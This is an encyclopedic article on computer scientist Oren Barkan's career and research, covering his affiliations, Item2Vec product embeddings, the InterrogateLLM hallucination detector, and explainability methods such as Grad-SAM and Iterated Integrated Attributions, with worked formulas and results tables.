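# Oren Barkan: from item embeddings at Microsoft to explainable AI at the Open University of Israel

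## Barkan's education, posts, collaborators and venues

Oren Barkan is an Israeli computer scientist who worked on recommender systems at Microsoft and now teaches at the Open University of Israel. Recommender systems predict which items a user will want, for example to list similar apps on an app's page in an online store. Much of his Microsoft work concerned embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent items, users or words. A program learns these lists so that similar things get similar numbers. Since 2023 most of his papers have been about explainable AI, which tries to show why a model produced a particular output. In the abstract for a seminar on 12 January 2026, on Ben-Gurion University's website, Barkan argues that the size and complexity of modern models make their outputs hard to understand, which limits people's ability to trust, debug and safely deploy the models.

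### Education and first papers

Barkan earned a B.Sc. in computer engineering and an M.Sc. in computer science at the Hebrew University, then a Ph.D. in computer science at Tel Aviv University, according to the biography that Ben-Gurion University posted with the abstract. His entry in dblp, a standard online computer science bibliography, dates his doctoral thesis, *Topics in Representation Learning*, to 2018. He had been publishing for seven years by then.

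Barkan's early papers have little to do with recommendation. *New developments in joint factor analysis for speaker verification* (Aronowitz and Barkan, 2011), the first in the bibliography, is about checking from a recording whether a speaker is who they claim to be. Aronowitz and Barkan refined a statistical method that separates the traits of a voice from the effects of the channel that carried it, and added a much faster approximate version. Hagai Aronowitz worked at IBM Research in Haifa.

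In a later, more practical paper, *On Leveraging Conversational Data for Building a Text Dependent Speaker Verification System*, Aronowitz and Barkan (2013) used recordings that Wells Fargo had collected from 750 people, who read out the digits zero to nine as a shared pass phrase. Most IBM customers could not supply that much data, whereas ordinary telephone conversations were plentiful. A system trained only on conversations had an equal error rate of 2.63%, which is the rate at the setting where wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally common. Training one component on the bank's recordings lowered it to 2.10%. They then kept only the quarter of each conversation that best matched the sounds of the pass phrase, and reached 1.90%. An existing IBM system that used no conversational data still did better, at 1.6%. The new system turned each recording into a short list of numbers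 and compared two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, a method Barkan later used to compare items.

Barkan, Weill and colleagues (2013), in *Fast High Dimensional Vector Multiplication Face Recognition*, worked on telling whether two photographs show the same person. Like the speaker system, their method used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate one person from another. Aronowitz and Lior Wolf, a professor at Tel Aviv University, were co-authors. Barkan also wrote three papers on computed tomography with Amir Averbuch and Shai Dekel between 2012 and 2017. They aimed to cut patients' X-ray dose by having the scanner adapt which measurements it takes. Another paper, from 2013, evaluated a speech test for early dementia.

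### IBM, Google and Microsoft

Ben-Gurion University's biography of Barkan mentions "AI research positions at IBM, Google, and Microsoft" but gives no dates, so the posts have to be dated from the affiliations printed on his papers. In August 2013 he gave both IBM Research in Haifa and Tel Aviv University as his affiliations. None of the affiliations that date his IBM and Microsoft work mentions Google. The bibliography has no papers from 2014 or 2015, so he may have worked at Google then, but the gap doesn't establish this.

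Barkan first listed Microsoft as an affiliation in March 2016, on *Item2Vec* (Barkan and Koenigstein, 2016), which introduced a way of learning embeddings for the products in a store. Barkan was still a doctoral student and also listed Tel Aviv University.

Barkan probably worked on a research team inside a Microsoft product group, not in Microsoft Research, the company's separate research division. His papers list his affiliation as "Microsoft" or "Microsoft Israel", never "Microsoft Research", and the data for *Item2Vec* came from Xbox Music and the Microsoft Store. His co-author Noam Koenigstein joined Microsoft's Xbox machine-learning research team in 2011 and later led recommendations research for the company's store, according to Tel Aviv University's page *Dr. Noam Koenigstein*. No source states which team Barkan belonged to, so "Microsoft" is the safe name for his employer.

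Nearly all of Barkan's patents belong to Microsoft. Ben-Gurion University counts 25. Patent Leaderboard's *Oren Barkan*, a page on a commercial site that ranks inventors from US patent data, lists 24 US grants between March 2019 and September 2025, 23 of them owned by Microsoft. These grants cover fewer separate inventions, since several titles recur and only 17 are distinct. Many correspond to papers. One has the same title as a 2021 conference paper, *Anchor-based Collaborative Filtering*, and several inventors on another, about generating playlists, also wrote a 2017 paper about Microsoft's Groove music service. The September 2025 grant does not show that Barkan was still at Microsoft, because patents take years to be granted. Five of his co-inventors on it wrote a paper with him in 2021.

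### The move to the Open University

Barkan moved gradually from Microsoft to university. In April 2020 he listed only Microsoft as his affiliation on Barkan, Rejwan and colleagues' *Bayesian Hierarchical Words Representation Learning* (2020), a method that improves the embeddings of rare words. By September he listed both Microsoft and Ariel University on Malkiel, Barkan and colleagues' *RecoBERT* (2020), which recommends wines from the text of their reviews. He listed only Ariel on Barkan, Fuchs and colleagues' *Explainable Recommendations via Attentive Multi-Persona Collaborative Filtering* (2020), a paper for that month's RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems. The Ben-Gurion biography doesn't mention Ariel, and it is unclear what post he held there.

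In June 2021 Barkan still listed both Ariel and Microsoft as his affiliations, on Ginzburg, Malkiel and colleagues' *Self-Supervised Document Similarity Ranking via Contextualized Language Models and Hierarchical Inference* (2021). The Open University's catalogue marks another paper from that month, Barkan, Hirsch and colleagues' *Cold Start revisited* (2021), as "externally published", which fits a later arrival. The first paper on which he listed the Open University seems to be Barkan, Caciularu and colleagues' *GAM* (2021), from September, where he also listed Microsoft Israel. In November he listed only the Open University, on Barkan, Hauon and colleagues' *Grad-SAM* (2021). He listed Microsoft again in December, on Barkan, Hirsch and colleagues' *Cold Item Integration in Deep Hybrid Recommenders via Tunable Stochastic Gates* (2021). Authors often list the place where they did the work,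 so the December paper doesn't show that Microsoft still employed him. His Open University post dates from about the summer of 2021.

Barkan's staff page at the Open University gives his rank as senior lecturer in the Department of Mathematics and Computer Science, which he translates as assistant professor. His personal site adds that he heads the OpenU AI Research group and lists his interests, including computer vision, language, audio and financial forecasting. Audio is a second line of research for him, and since 2018 he and several co-authors have published on programs that take a sound and estimate which synthesizer settings would reproduce it. The bibliography has nothing on financial forecasting up to October 2024.

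### Collaborators

Noam Koenigstein, now at Tel Aviv University, co-authored 34 of the 39 conference papers and posters that dblp lists for Barkan from 2016 to October 2024, including every one from 2021 on.

The group around the two of them has changed. Ori Katz, Avi Caciularu and Itzik Malkiel joined in 2019 and 2020, and each was at both Microsoft and an Israeli university: Katz at the Technion, Caciularu at Bar-Ilan and Malkiel at Tel Aviv. Jonathan Weill, another Microsoft co-author, had already worked with Barkan on the face-recognition and tomography papers of 2013. This group wrote most of the work on embeddings. It also began the work on explanation, as Katz, Caciularu and Malkiel all co-wrote *GAM* and *Grad-SAM*, two methods for showing which parts of an input mattered to a model. So Barkan had started working on explanation before he joined the Open University.

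Since 2023, Barkan's most frequent new co-author has been Yehonatan Elisha, a doctoral candidate at Tel Aviv University whom Barkan and Koenigstein jointly supervise. Elisha has written at least 14 conference papers with them, nearly all on explanation. Other co-authors from these years include Yuval Asher, Amit Eshel, Yonatan Toib, Veronika Bogina and Yahlly Schein.

Barkan also continued to work with Microsoft staff. Malkiel stayed at the company, which describes him as a principal researcher on Dynamics 365 Sales, its software for sales teams. In 2023 he, Barkan and others published a method for splitting sales calls into topics, for use in that product.

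### InterrogateLLM

A larger project by the same partnership produced a detector of hallucinations, the false but plausible answers that language models sometimes give. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) presented it in *InterrogateLLM* at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Three of the six authors were at Microsoft, Barkan was at the Open University, and Koenigstein and Weill were at Tel Aviv University.

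The idea comes from police interviews, in which a liar's story tends to shift when the questions come round again. The method has four steps:

1. A language model receives a few example questions with their answers, then the real question Q, and produces an answer.
2. The program reverses the examples, so that each answer comes before its question, and puts the new answer at the end. A language model, either the same one or another, then has to guess what the question was. It does this K times (five in the main experiments), with rising randomness.
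3. An embedding model converts Q and each guess into vectors.
4. The score is the average cosine similarity between Q and the guesses, (1/K) · Σ cos(Q, Qₖ). If it falls below a set threshold, the program flags the answer as a hallucination.

Guessing the question from a false answer should produce a different question. If a model names the wrong cast for a film, the guesses will tend to be about other films. The method needs no outside source of facts and no access to the model's internals.

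Yehuda and colleagues tested the detector on film casts, books' authors and publication years, and facts about countries such as their capitals. On films, the smaller of two Llama-2 models hallucinated 87% of the time, partly because the standard was strict. An answer counted as false if its overlap with the true cast list was under 80%, so leaving actors out could be enough. On those answers the detector reached a balanced accuracy of 81%, where guessing would give 50%. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier detector that repeats the same question and checks whether the answers agree, reached 63%. Much of that gap depends on the threshold used for each method. By AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, the figures were 0.874 and 0.820. The detector was weakest on GPT-3's answers about books, with a balanced accuracy of 67% at best.

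The method is still used for comparison in newer work, including *CHORD*, an October 2026 paper on detecting hallucinations across different language models. *CHORD* uses a modified version because the original suits factual questions and the newer tests also cover other kinds.

### Where the papers appeared

The table combines dblp's list, which stops in October 2024, with later papers from Elisha's publication page. The Open University of Israel also lists the four most recent AAAI papers. Later work that Barkan wrote without Elisha may be missing, so the totals are minimums.

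| Conference | Field | To October 2024 | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICASSP | speech and signal processing | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| CIKM | information and knowledge management | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| AAAI | artificial intelligence in general | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| RecSys | recommender systems | 6 (two are posters) | 0 | 6 |
| ICDM | data mining | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| ICCV | computer vision | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| EMNLP, with its *Findings* | language processing | 2 | 2 | 4 |
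| ACL, with its *Findings* | language processing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Interspeech | speech | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| MLSP | machine learning for signal processing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| WWW | the web | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Five others | various | 4 | 1 | 5 |

That makes 57 conference papers. Six journal articles bring the total to 63, and Ben-Gurion University's figure of "more than 70" probably includes preprints.

Barkan has published most often at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, which is unusual for someone who works on recommendation and explanation. Of his nine papers there, three deal with voices or synthesizers, three with recommender systems, and three with text and conversations. His eight papers at CIKM include work on both embeddings and explanation. His last paper at RecSys dates from 2022. Since then he has published his papers on explaining recommendations at WWW, the information-retrieval conference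 SIGIR, and AAAI. All four of his AAAI papers from 2025 and 2026 are about explaining or interpreting models.

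## Item2Vec and learned representations of items

App pages in Microsoft's Windows 10 Store had a list of similar apps headed "People also like". To make such a list, a store has to know which items are similar. Many people shop without logging in, so the store often can't identify the customer and has only records of which items were ordered together. In 2016 Barkan and Koenigstein set out to learn item embeddings from records like these.

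Item2Vec is a form of collaborative filtering, which means it recommends items from patterns in what users chose, without using descriptions of them. Many collaborative methods learn an embedding for every user as well as every item. Item2Vec leaves out the users, so it can work from anonymous orders. This also saves computing time, because a music service may have hundreds of millions of users but only tens of thousands of artists.

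### How Item2Vec works

Item2Vec adapts word2vec, a program for learning word embeddings that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. Barkan and Koenigstein used the variant called skip-gram with negative sampling. Skip-gram uses each word in a text to predict the words near it. Every word has two vectors, u for when it is the middle word and v for when it is a neighbour. If the dot product of uᵢ and vⱼ is large, the model gives word j a high probability of appearing near word i.

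Calculating that probability exactly requires comparing word i with the whole vocabulary, which may contain a million words. Negative sampling avoids this by training the program only to distinguish a real neighbour from a few random words.

In Item2Vec a basket of items takes the place of a sentence. Barkan and Koenigstein ignored the order of the items and counted every pair in a basket as neighbours, however large the basket. They accepted that this might not suit cases where timing matters. For a basket of K items, Barkan and Koenigstein maximise

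(1/K) · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [ log σ(uᵢ·vⱼ) + Σₙ log σ(−uᵢ·vₙ) ]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term grows when two items from the same basket have a large dot product. The second grows when item i has a low dot product with each of N random items. Popular items turn up more often among the random ones, in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4.

A basket with a keyboard cover, a sleeve and a power supply for a Surface tablet gives six ordered pairs, because each item is used to predict the other two. For simplicity, this example uses one random comparison per real pair (N = 1). If every dot product starts at zero, each σ is 0.5, and each pair contributes log 0.5 + log 0.5 = −1.39. The objective is then 6 × (−1.39) / 3 = −2.77. If training raises the dot product to 2 for the real pairs and lowers it to −1 for the random ones, each pair contributes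 log 0.88 + log 0.73 = −0.44, and the objective rises to −0.88. Its highest possible value is zero. Barkan and Koenigstein set N to 15, so this basket would involve 90 random comparisons alongside the six real ones.

Before training, the program also removes some occurrences of the most common items, which would otherwise dominate the rest. It drops an item with probability 1 − √(ρ/f), where f is the item's frequency and ρ is a threshold. With the threshold of 0.001 used for store orders, an item that makes up 1% of purchases disappears from about 68% of its baskets. Items that make up 0.1% of purchases or less always stay.

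After training, the program keeps only the u vectors and compares items by cosine similarity, as Aronowitz and Barkan had compared voice recordings. Two items can have similar vectors even if nobody buys both. People rarely buy two rival phone cases at once, but they buy each with the same phones and chargers, so the cases get similar vectors.

### The tests on Microsoft's data

Barkan and Koenigstein tested the method on two private datasets. One recorded which artists Xbox Music users had played, with 9 million records covering 732,000 users and 49,000 artists. The other contained 379,000 Microsoft Store orders of two or more items. It covered 1,706 products and had no information about the buyers.

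They compared Item2Vec with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of compressing a large table into short vectors. Here the table recorded how often each pair of items occurred together, adjusted for how common each item was.

The main test was whether similar artists belonged to the same genre. Each artist's predicted genre was the most common one among the artist's eight nearest neighbours, and the prediction counted as correct if it matched the artist's label.

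| Artists tested | SVD | Item2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 most popular | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| 10,000 most popular | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| 20,000 most popular | 73.8% | 77.9% |
| 10,000 unpopular | 58.4% | 68.0% |

In the abstract, Barkan and Koenigstein call Item2Vec "competitive" with SVD, but they conclude that it represents items better, especially unpopular ones. Its lead was 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points for popular artists and 9.6 points for artists with fewer than 15 listeners. They attributed this to negative sampling and the thinning out of popular items. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing either step.

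Genre is also an indirect measure. The labels came from the web and were sometimes wrong, as when the rapper DMX appeared under R&B. The store's products had no labels, so Barkan and Koenigstein could only compare the two methods' lists by eye. For Windows Server 2012 R2, Item2Vec listed other server licences, while SVD's list included two toy sets and a download code for a basketball game. Neither test measured whether customers clicked on the recommendations or bought anything.

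### Precursors and settings

Others had applied word2vec to shopping before Item2Vec. *E-commerce in Your Inbox*, by Grbovic, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2016), described a Yahoo system that used the purchases listed in users' e-mail receipts to choose adverts. Yahoo launched the system in late 2014, and Grbovic and colleagues presented the work in August 2015, seven months before Item2Vec appeared. Their method, prod2vec, learned from 280 million purchases by 29 million users. In live tests, its adverts had a click-through rate 9% higher than other adverts in Yahoo Mail.

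The two methods define neighbouring items differently. Prod2vec uses each user's purchases in chronological order, so it requires data on which receipts belong to the same person. One version of Prod2vec doesn't use items on the same receipt to predict each other, whereas those were the only pairs available to Item2Vec in the Microsoft Store orders. Barkan and Koenigstein learned product embeddings from anonymous, unordered baskets, though they were not the first to use word2vec for product embeddings.

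Caselles-Dupré, Lesaint and Royo-Letelier (2018) later found, in *Word2vec applied to Recommendation*, that methods of this kind depend heavily on their settings. They trained about 300,000 models on four datasets and measured how often the next item in a user's history was among a model's top ten predictions. Tuning raised this hit rate from 11.2% to 23.8% on one music dataset and from 3.1% to 26.3% on clicks at a Hungarian news site, but only from 22.2% to 26.3% on an online shop's sales.

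The best settings used 110 to 150 passes through the data, whereas Barkan and Koenigstein used 20. On three of the four datasets, it also helped to pick the random items mostly from the unpopular ones, the reverse of the word2vec default that Item2Vec kept. *Meta-Prod2Vec* (2016) had added facts about the items, such as a song's artist, to prod2vec. After tuning both, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues found that even without these facts, plain skip-gram did better on one music dataset and about equally well on the other.

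Chamberlain, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *Tuning Word2vec for Large Scale Recommendation Systems*, objected that such tuned models need far more computing than a large company can spare. They worked at Twitter, and they repeated the tuning while keeping the running time the same as with the default settings. Tuning still improved the hit rate by 138% on average, although the gain was only 7% for retweets. In a live test on Twitter's "Who To Follow" feature, tuned settings raised the follow rate by 15%. *Two Is Better Than One* (2022), a paper on recommending products that go together, also calls the default settings "almost always suboptimal" for this kind of data. Barkan and Koenigstein reported no systematic search for good settings, so their margin over SVD applies to one configuration and might be quite different after tuning.

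### New and rare items

Barkan, Katz and Koenigstein point out in *Neural Attentive Multiview Machines* (2020) that Item2Vec cannot recommend an item that nobody has used yet. This is the cold-start problem, the difficulty of recommending items with little or no usage history.

One solution is to predict the missing embedding from a description of the item. In *The Deep Journey from Content to Collaborative Filtering*, Barkan, Koenigstein and Yogev (2016) first ran Item2Vec on films that people had already rated. They then trained a neural network to reproduce each film's embedding from its plot summary, release year, genres, actors, directors and languages. These details are available before anyone watches a film, so the network can also predict embeddings for new films.

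To test this, they hid some films from the network and predicted their embeddings. They then ranked the films by similarity to each predicted embedding and noted how far down the list the hidden film came. With all the information, it came 5.4% of the way down on average, where guessing would give 50%. The release year alone gave 15.4%, which was better than the plot (17.2%) or the genres (21.4%). They thought this was because people in the MovieLens dataset often watch films released around the same time. For apps in the Windows Store, the description alone gave 2.35%. The target in all these tests was Item2Vec's own embedding, so the figures measure how well a description can replace usage data, not whether anyone liked the recommendations.

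The finished version, *CB2CF* (2019), was designed for Microsoft Store services with around a billion users. It did better than another model that works from descriptions on completely cold items, which have no usage data.

Rare items are a milder case, with some usage data but too little to learn from. *Cold item recommendations via hierarchical Item2vec* (Barkan, Caciularu and colleagues, 2020) uses a hierarchy of tags, in which a song might come under an artist and the artist under a genre. The tags have embeddings too, and the model pulls each item's embedding towards those of its parent tags.

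The same seven researchers gave the mathematics for a more general model. Barkan, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Learning via Variational Bayesian Networks*, add a penalty to the objective for each item:

−½ · τᵢ · ‖uᵢ − sᵢ‖²

Here sᵢ is the average of the parents' embeddings, and τᵢ is the strength of the pull, which the model learns. Each time the item occurs alongside another, the data add a term. A song with few plays has few such terms, so its embedding stays close to the artist's, while a hit has enough of them to outweigh the penalty. The model also learns a probability distribution for each item instead of a single point, which gives a measure of how uncertain the embedding is. In tests on words, recommendations and medical data, it beat the alternatives by the widest margin on rare items.

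### Users whose interests depend on the offer

Item2Vec does not embed users. Recommenders that do usually give each user one fixed embedding, even though different parts of a person's history matter for different recommendations. *Attentive Item2Vec* (2020) introduced a user embedding that changes with the item being considered for recommendation.

The model uses attention, a technique for giving some inputs more weight than others. It compares the item being scored with each item in the user's history and turns the results into weights that add up to one. The user's embedding is then a weighted sum over the history. If someone watched a war film last week and the first film of a fantasy series ten years ago, the older film can get most of the weight when the model scores the fantasy sequel, and the recent one can when it scores another war film.

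In *Not All Memories Created Equal* (2023), Gaiger, Barkan and colleagues extended the model and reported better accuracy than leading alternatives on five public datasets. They also used the attention weights to interpret the extended model's recommendations.

### What the dimensions mean

Since Item2Vec, many large recommendation systems have adopted two-tower models, in which one network produces an embedding of the user, another produces an embedding of the item, and a scoring function combines them. Some newer models instead give each item a short code and generate the code of the item to recommend. One of these, *HiD-VAE* (2025), uses a language model to choose a hierarchy of tags for items that have none, so people don't have to tag them by hand.

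Embeddings are still central to most recommenders, but their individual numbers usually have no clear meaning. For example, no single number in a film's embedding stands for comedy. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha et al., 2025), which Barkan and Koenigstein co-wrote, uses a sparse autoencoder to try to find clear meanings in embeddings. This small network rewrites an embedding as a few active units, which are often easier to interpret, and then rebuilds the embedding from them. Researchers had already used sparse autoencoders on language models.

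A recommender adds a difficulty, because its predictions depend on how a user's embedding and an item's embedding combine. Suppose the score is their dot product, the user's embedding is (5, 0) and the item's is (1, 1), so the score is 5. If the autoencoder rebuilds the item as (1, 0.8), the score stays at 5. If it makes an error of the same size in the first coordinate, rebuilding the item as (0.8, 1), the score falls to 4, which affects what the user sees.

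Arviv and colleagues therefore added a prediction-level loss:

L_pred = average of (ŷ − ỹ)² over a sample of user–item pairs

In this formula, ŷ is the recommender's original score and ỹ is its score from the rebuilt embeddings. The recommender's weights stay fixed, and only the autoencoder learns from the error. Without this loss, the rebuilt embeddings produced top-thirty lists that matched the original ones poorly. Giving the loss more weight improved the match, but too much weight made the units less sparse and harder to interpret.

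They tested two recommenders, matrix factorization and neural collaborative filtering (NCF), on MovieLens films and on artists from the music site Last.FM. Matrix factorization scores an item by a dot product, while NCF uses a small neural network. GPT-4.5 suggested a label for each unit based on the items that activated it most. Purity is the share of a unit's top items that carry that label in the dataset.

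| Unit | Matrix factorization, top 10 | Top 50 | NCF, top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy (films) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Horror (films) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Animation (films) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Crime (films) | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Action (films) | 0.90 | 0.60 | no unit | no unit |
| Metal (music) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Country (music) | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

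The results are good for some genres and weak for others. Arviv and colleagues describe the match for country music as near-perfect, but this holds only for the first ten or twenty artists. They attribute some low scores to missing labels, since the NCF crime unit also responded to crime stories that MovieLens doesn't label as crime. The top-ten figures are probably too high, because GPT-4.5 chose the labels after seeing the top items. Other units tracked a film's decade or its popularity.

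Since the autoencoder can turn units back into an embedding, researchers can change one unit and see how the recommendations respond. When Arviv and colleagues increased a single unit for Bob Dylan in the Last.FM data, he entered the top thirty recommendations for people who mostly listened to metal, contemporary pop or electronic music. They also steered users under eighteen towards children's films and reduced horror for sensitive users. They call these interventions "preliminary". All of them used stored data, so it is not known whether those listeners would have wanted to hear Dylan.

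Other researchers at Tel Aviv University found a much smaller effect in a follow-up study. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of fashion items from Amazon and found that six of 50 units responded mainly to women's clothing. Multiplying those units by 1.5 raised the share of women's items in 50 users' recommendations from 53% to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. The effect may have been small because they trained the autoencoder only on item embeddings but then adjusted the units for users.

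## Attribution methods for vision and language models

Barkan's work on explanation began with a recommender system. At RecSys in September 2020, Barkan and colleagues presented a model that represents each user as several "personas", each an embedding for one kind of taste. Like *Attentive Item2Vec*, it uses attention to adapt the user's embedding to the item it considers, but it weights personas instead of past items. Personas that match the item better get more weight, and the one with the largest weight serves as the explanation for the recommendation.

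The explanation is clear only if one persona has most of the weight. The training objective therefore favours a single persona when the user chose the item and an even spread across personas when the item is random. For one randomly picked MovieLens user, a version with four personas produced one for horror, one for old romances and musicals, one for war and adventure films, and a fourth that largely duplicated the romances. Barkan and colleagues tested how accurate the recommendations were and how well they matched each user's mix of tastes, but this example was their only evidence for the explanations.

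In 2021 Barkan moved from models with built-in explanations to methods for explaining networks that are already trained. Most of his methods since then produce attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. *GAM*, from September 2021, computes them for image networks by combining the networks' internal activations with gradients.

### Grad-SAM

Grad-SAM, a method for transformers, came two months after *GAM*. A transformer is a neural network that splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and revises each token's embedding, layer by layer, using the other tokens. Its attention weights determine how much each token draws on every other one. Each layer computes these weights several times in parallel, in units called heads. The standard version of BERT, the language model that Barkan and colleagues explained, has 12 layers of 12 heads,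 so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for every text.

Those weights can be misleading as an explanation. A large weight shows that the model used a word, but not whether the word raised or lowered the score for the predicted class. The gradient provides this information by measuring how much the output would change if one number in the model rose slightly.

Grad-SAM multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative gradients to zero, and averages the results. The score for token i is

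rᵢ = (1/LMN) · Σₗ Σₘ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · max(0, Gᵢⱼ)

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention that token i receives from token j in head m of layer l, and Gᵢⱼ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. L, M and N are the numbers of layers, heads and tokens. A token scores highly if it receives a lot of attention and if more attention would raise the class score further.

Barkan and colleagues removed the negative gradients because they had found many attention weights close to zero with negative gradients. Each of these weights matters little, but together they can cancel out the few that matter. For example, a word might have one attention weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.4, which contributes 0.20, and ten weights of 0.02 with gradients of −1.5, which together contribute −0.30. The word's total is then −0.10, but with the negative gradients removed it is 0.20.

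To test the scores, they kept only the top 20% of tokens in each text (30% for IMDB film reviews), masked the rest, and checked how well BERT could still classify it. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for news articles and film reviews.

| Tokens ranked by | AgNews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| No masking (full text) | 0.942 | 0.957 |
| Attention alone | 0.855 | 0.837 |
| Attention × gradient, negatives kept | 0.778 | 0.743 |
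| Positive gradients alone | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.921 | 0.949 |

Most of the improvement came from dropping the negative gradients. With those removed, attention added only 0.010 on news and 0.003 on reviews.

A second test masked the top 20% of tokens instead and measured how far accuracy fell. A bigger fall means the top-ranked tokens mattered more to the model's predictions. On sentences from film reviews, accuracy fell by 19.5 points with Grad-SAM and by 16.5 with a rival that uses only the attention of the token BERT classifies from. On news articles the rival did better, with a fall of 17.7 points against 14.0, although Barkan and colleagues wrote that Grad-SAM outperformed the other methods. According to the 2023 survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, the general approach also suits transformers that process images.

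### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Barkan's next methods built on Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced this method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to fix a weakness of plain gradients. When a model's confidence in its answer is already near its maximum, a small change to the input may have no effect, so the gradient can be zero even for a feature that was decisive.

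Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient method assigns x an attribution of zero, although x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1.

Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information. For images this is usually a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

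IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives x an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in output. A program approximates the integral by computing 20 to 300 gradients.

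The attributions always add up to the change in output, a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the change in output, but it doesn't determine how to divide that change among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which move from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to the first input. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, attributes half to each. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one over the other "somewhat subjective".

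The straight path from the baseline to the input can also distort the attributions. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, moved a bump around in a simple function of two variables and tracked the attributions at a fixed point. The attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point, even though the bump never came near the point itself.

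### Iterated Integrated Attributions

Integrated Gradients varies only the input. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) presented Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), a method that also varies what the network computes internally. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, IIA uses the activation maps that record where each filter responded. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and treat them as tokens, so for these models IIA uses attention weights instead.

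The simpler version, IIA2, integrates over the input image and the last layer:

1. The program blends the image with a blank reference in ten steps, ending with the full image.
2. For each blend, it runs the network as far as the last layer and scales that layer's maps up to full strength, again in ten steps.
3. For each of the 100 combinations, it finishes the prediction and calculates the gradients of the class score with respect to the scaled maps.
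4. It combines maps and gradients, averages the results and enlarges them to the size of the image. This gives a saliency map, a picture of which regions mattered.

As a formula, with n = 10 steps, the map is

m ≈ (1/n²) · Σⱼ (uⱼ − rⱼ) ∘ Σₖ qⱼₖ

where uⱼ is the last layer's output for the j-th blend, rⱼ is its reference value, and ∘ means multiplying element by element. For convolutional networks, qⱼₖ is the scaled maps times their gradients. For transformers, it multiplies attention weights by their gradients, as Grad-SAM does, and combines them across layers.

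IIA3 also integrates over the second-to-last layer. Barkan and colleagues chose late layers because they respond to whole objects, while early layers mostly detect edges and other simple features.

Each extra layer multiplies the number of combinations by ten, so IIA2 needs 100 and IIA3 needs 1,000, compared with 10 for Integrated Gradients with the same step size. Barkan and colleagues calculated that the running times would be similar on a graphics processor large enough to handle all the combinations at once. On smaller hardware, IIA would be slower.

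They tested it on three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The insertion test reveals an image's pixels in order of importance, and a high score means the model recognises the object early. The deletion test removes the most important pixels first, so a low score is better.

| Model and test | Integrated Gradients | Best earlier method | IIA2 | IIA3 |
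|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 (convolutional), insertion | 37.55 | 48.22 | 48.05 | 48.53 |
| ResNet101, deletion | 13.46 | 13.46 | 12.82 | 12.16 |
| ViT-Base (transformer), insertion | 35.07 | 49.65 | 50.49 | 51.26 |
| ViT-Base, deletion | 17.90 | 13.77 | 13.12 | 12.38 |

In 2023, IIA3 led on all four. It beat Integrated Gradients by a wide margin, but on ResNet insertion it beat the best earlier method by only 0.31. Varying both the image and the last layer worked better than varying either alone. On ViT-Base, varying both scored 50.49 on insertion, compared with 45.86 for the image alone and 41.66 for the last layer alone.

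The choice of layer also changed the ranking. On ResNet101, a version that used the second-to-last layer instead of the last scored 10.32 on deletion, better than IIA3. That layer's maps have 14 × 14 cells instead of 7 × 7, so they pick out smaller regions. But this version did worse than IIA2 on every test except those that involved removing the most important pixels first.

### Language models in 2024

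Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024) adapted path integration to language models in *Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration*. Their method integrates over a model's attention scores, starting from random baselines instead of a fixed one. Each baseline gives a different set of attributions, and the user keeps the set that does best on a chosen metric. They compared 11 explanation methods on five language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and reported that theirs did best across four datasets and five metrics. Choosing the attributions by a metric gives the method an advantage when it is evaluated on the same metric. Elisha presented *BEE*, another method that adapts to a metric, in March 2025.

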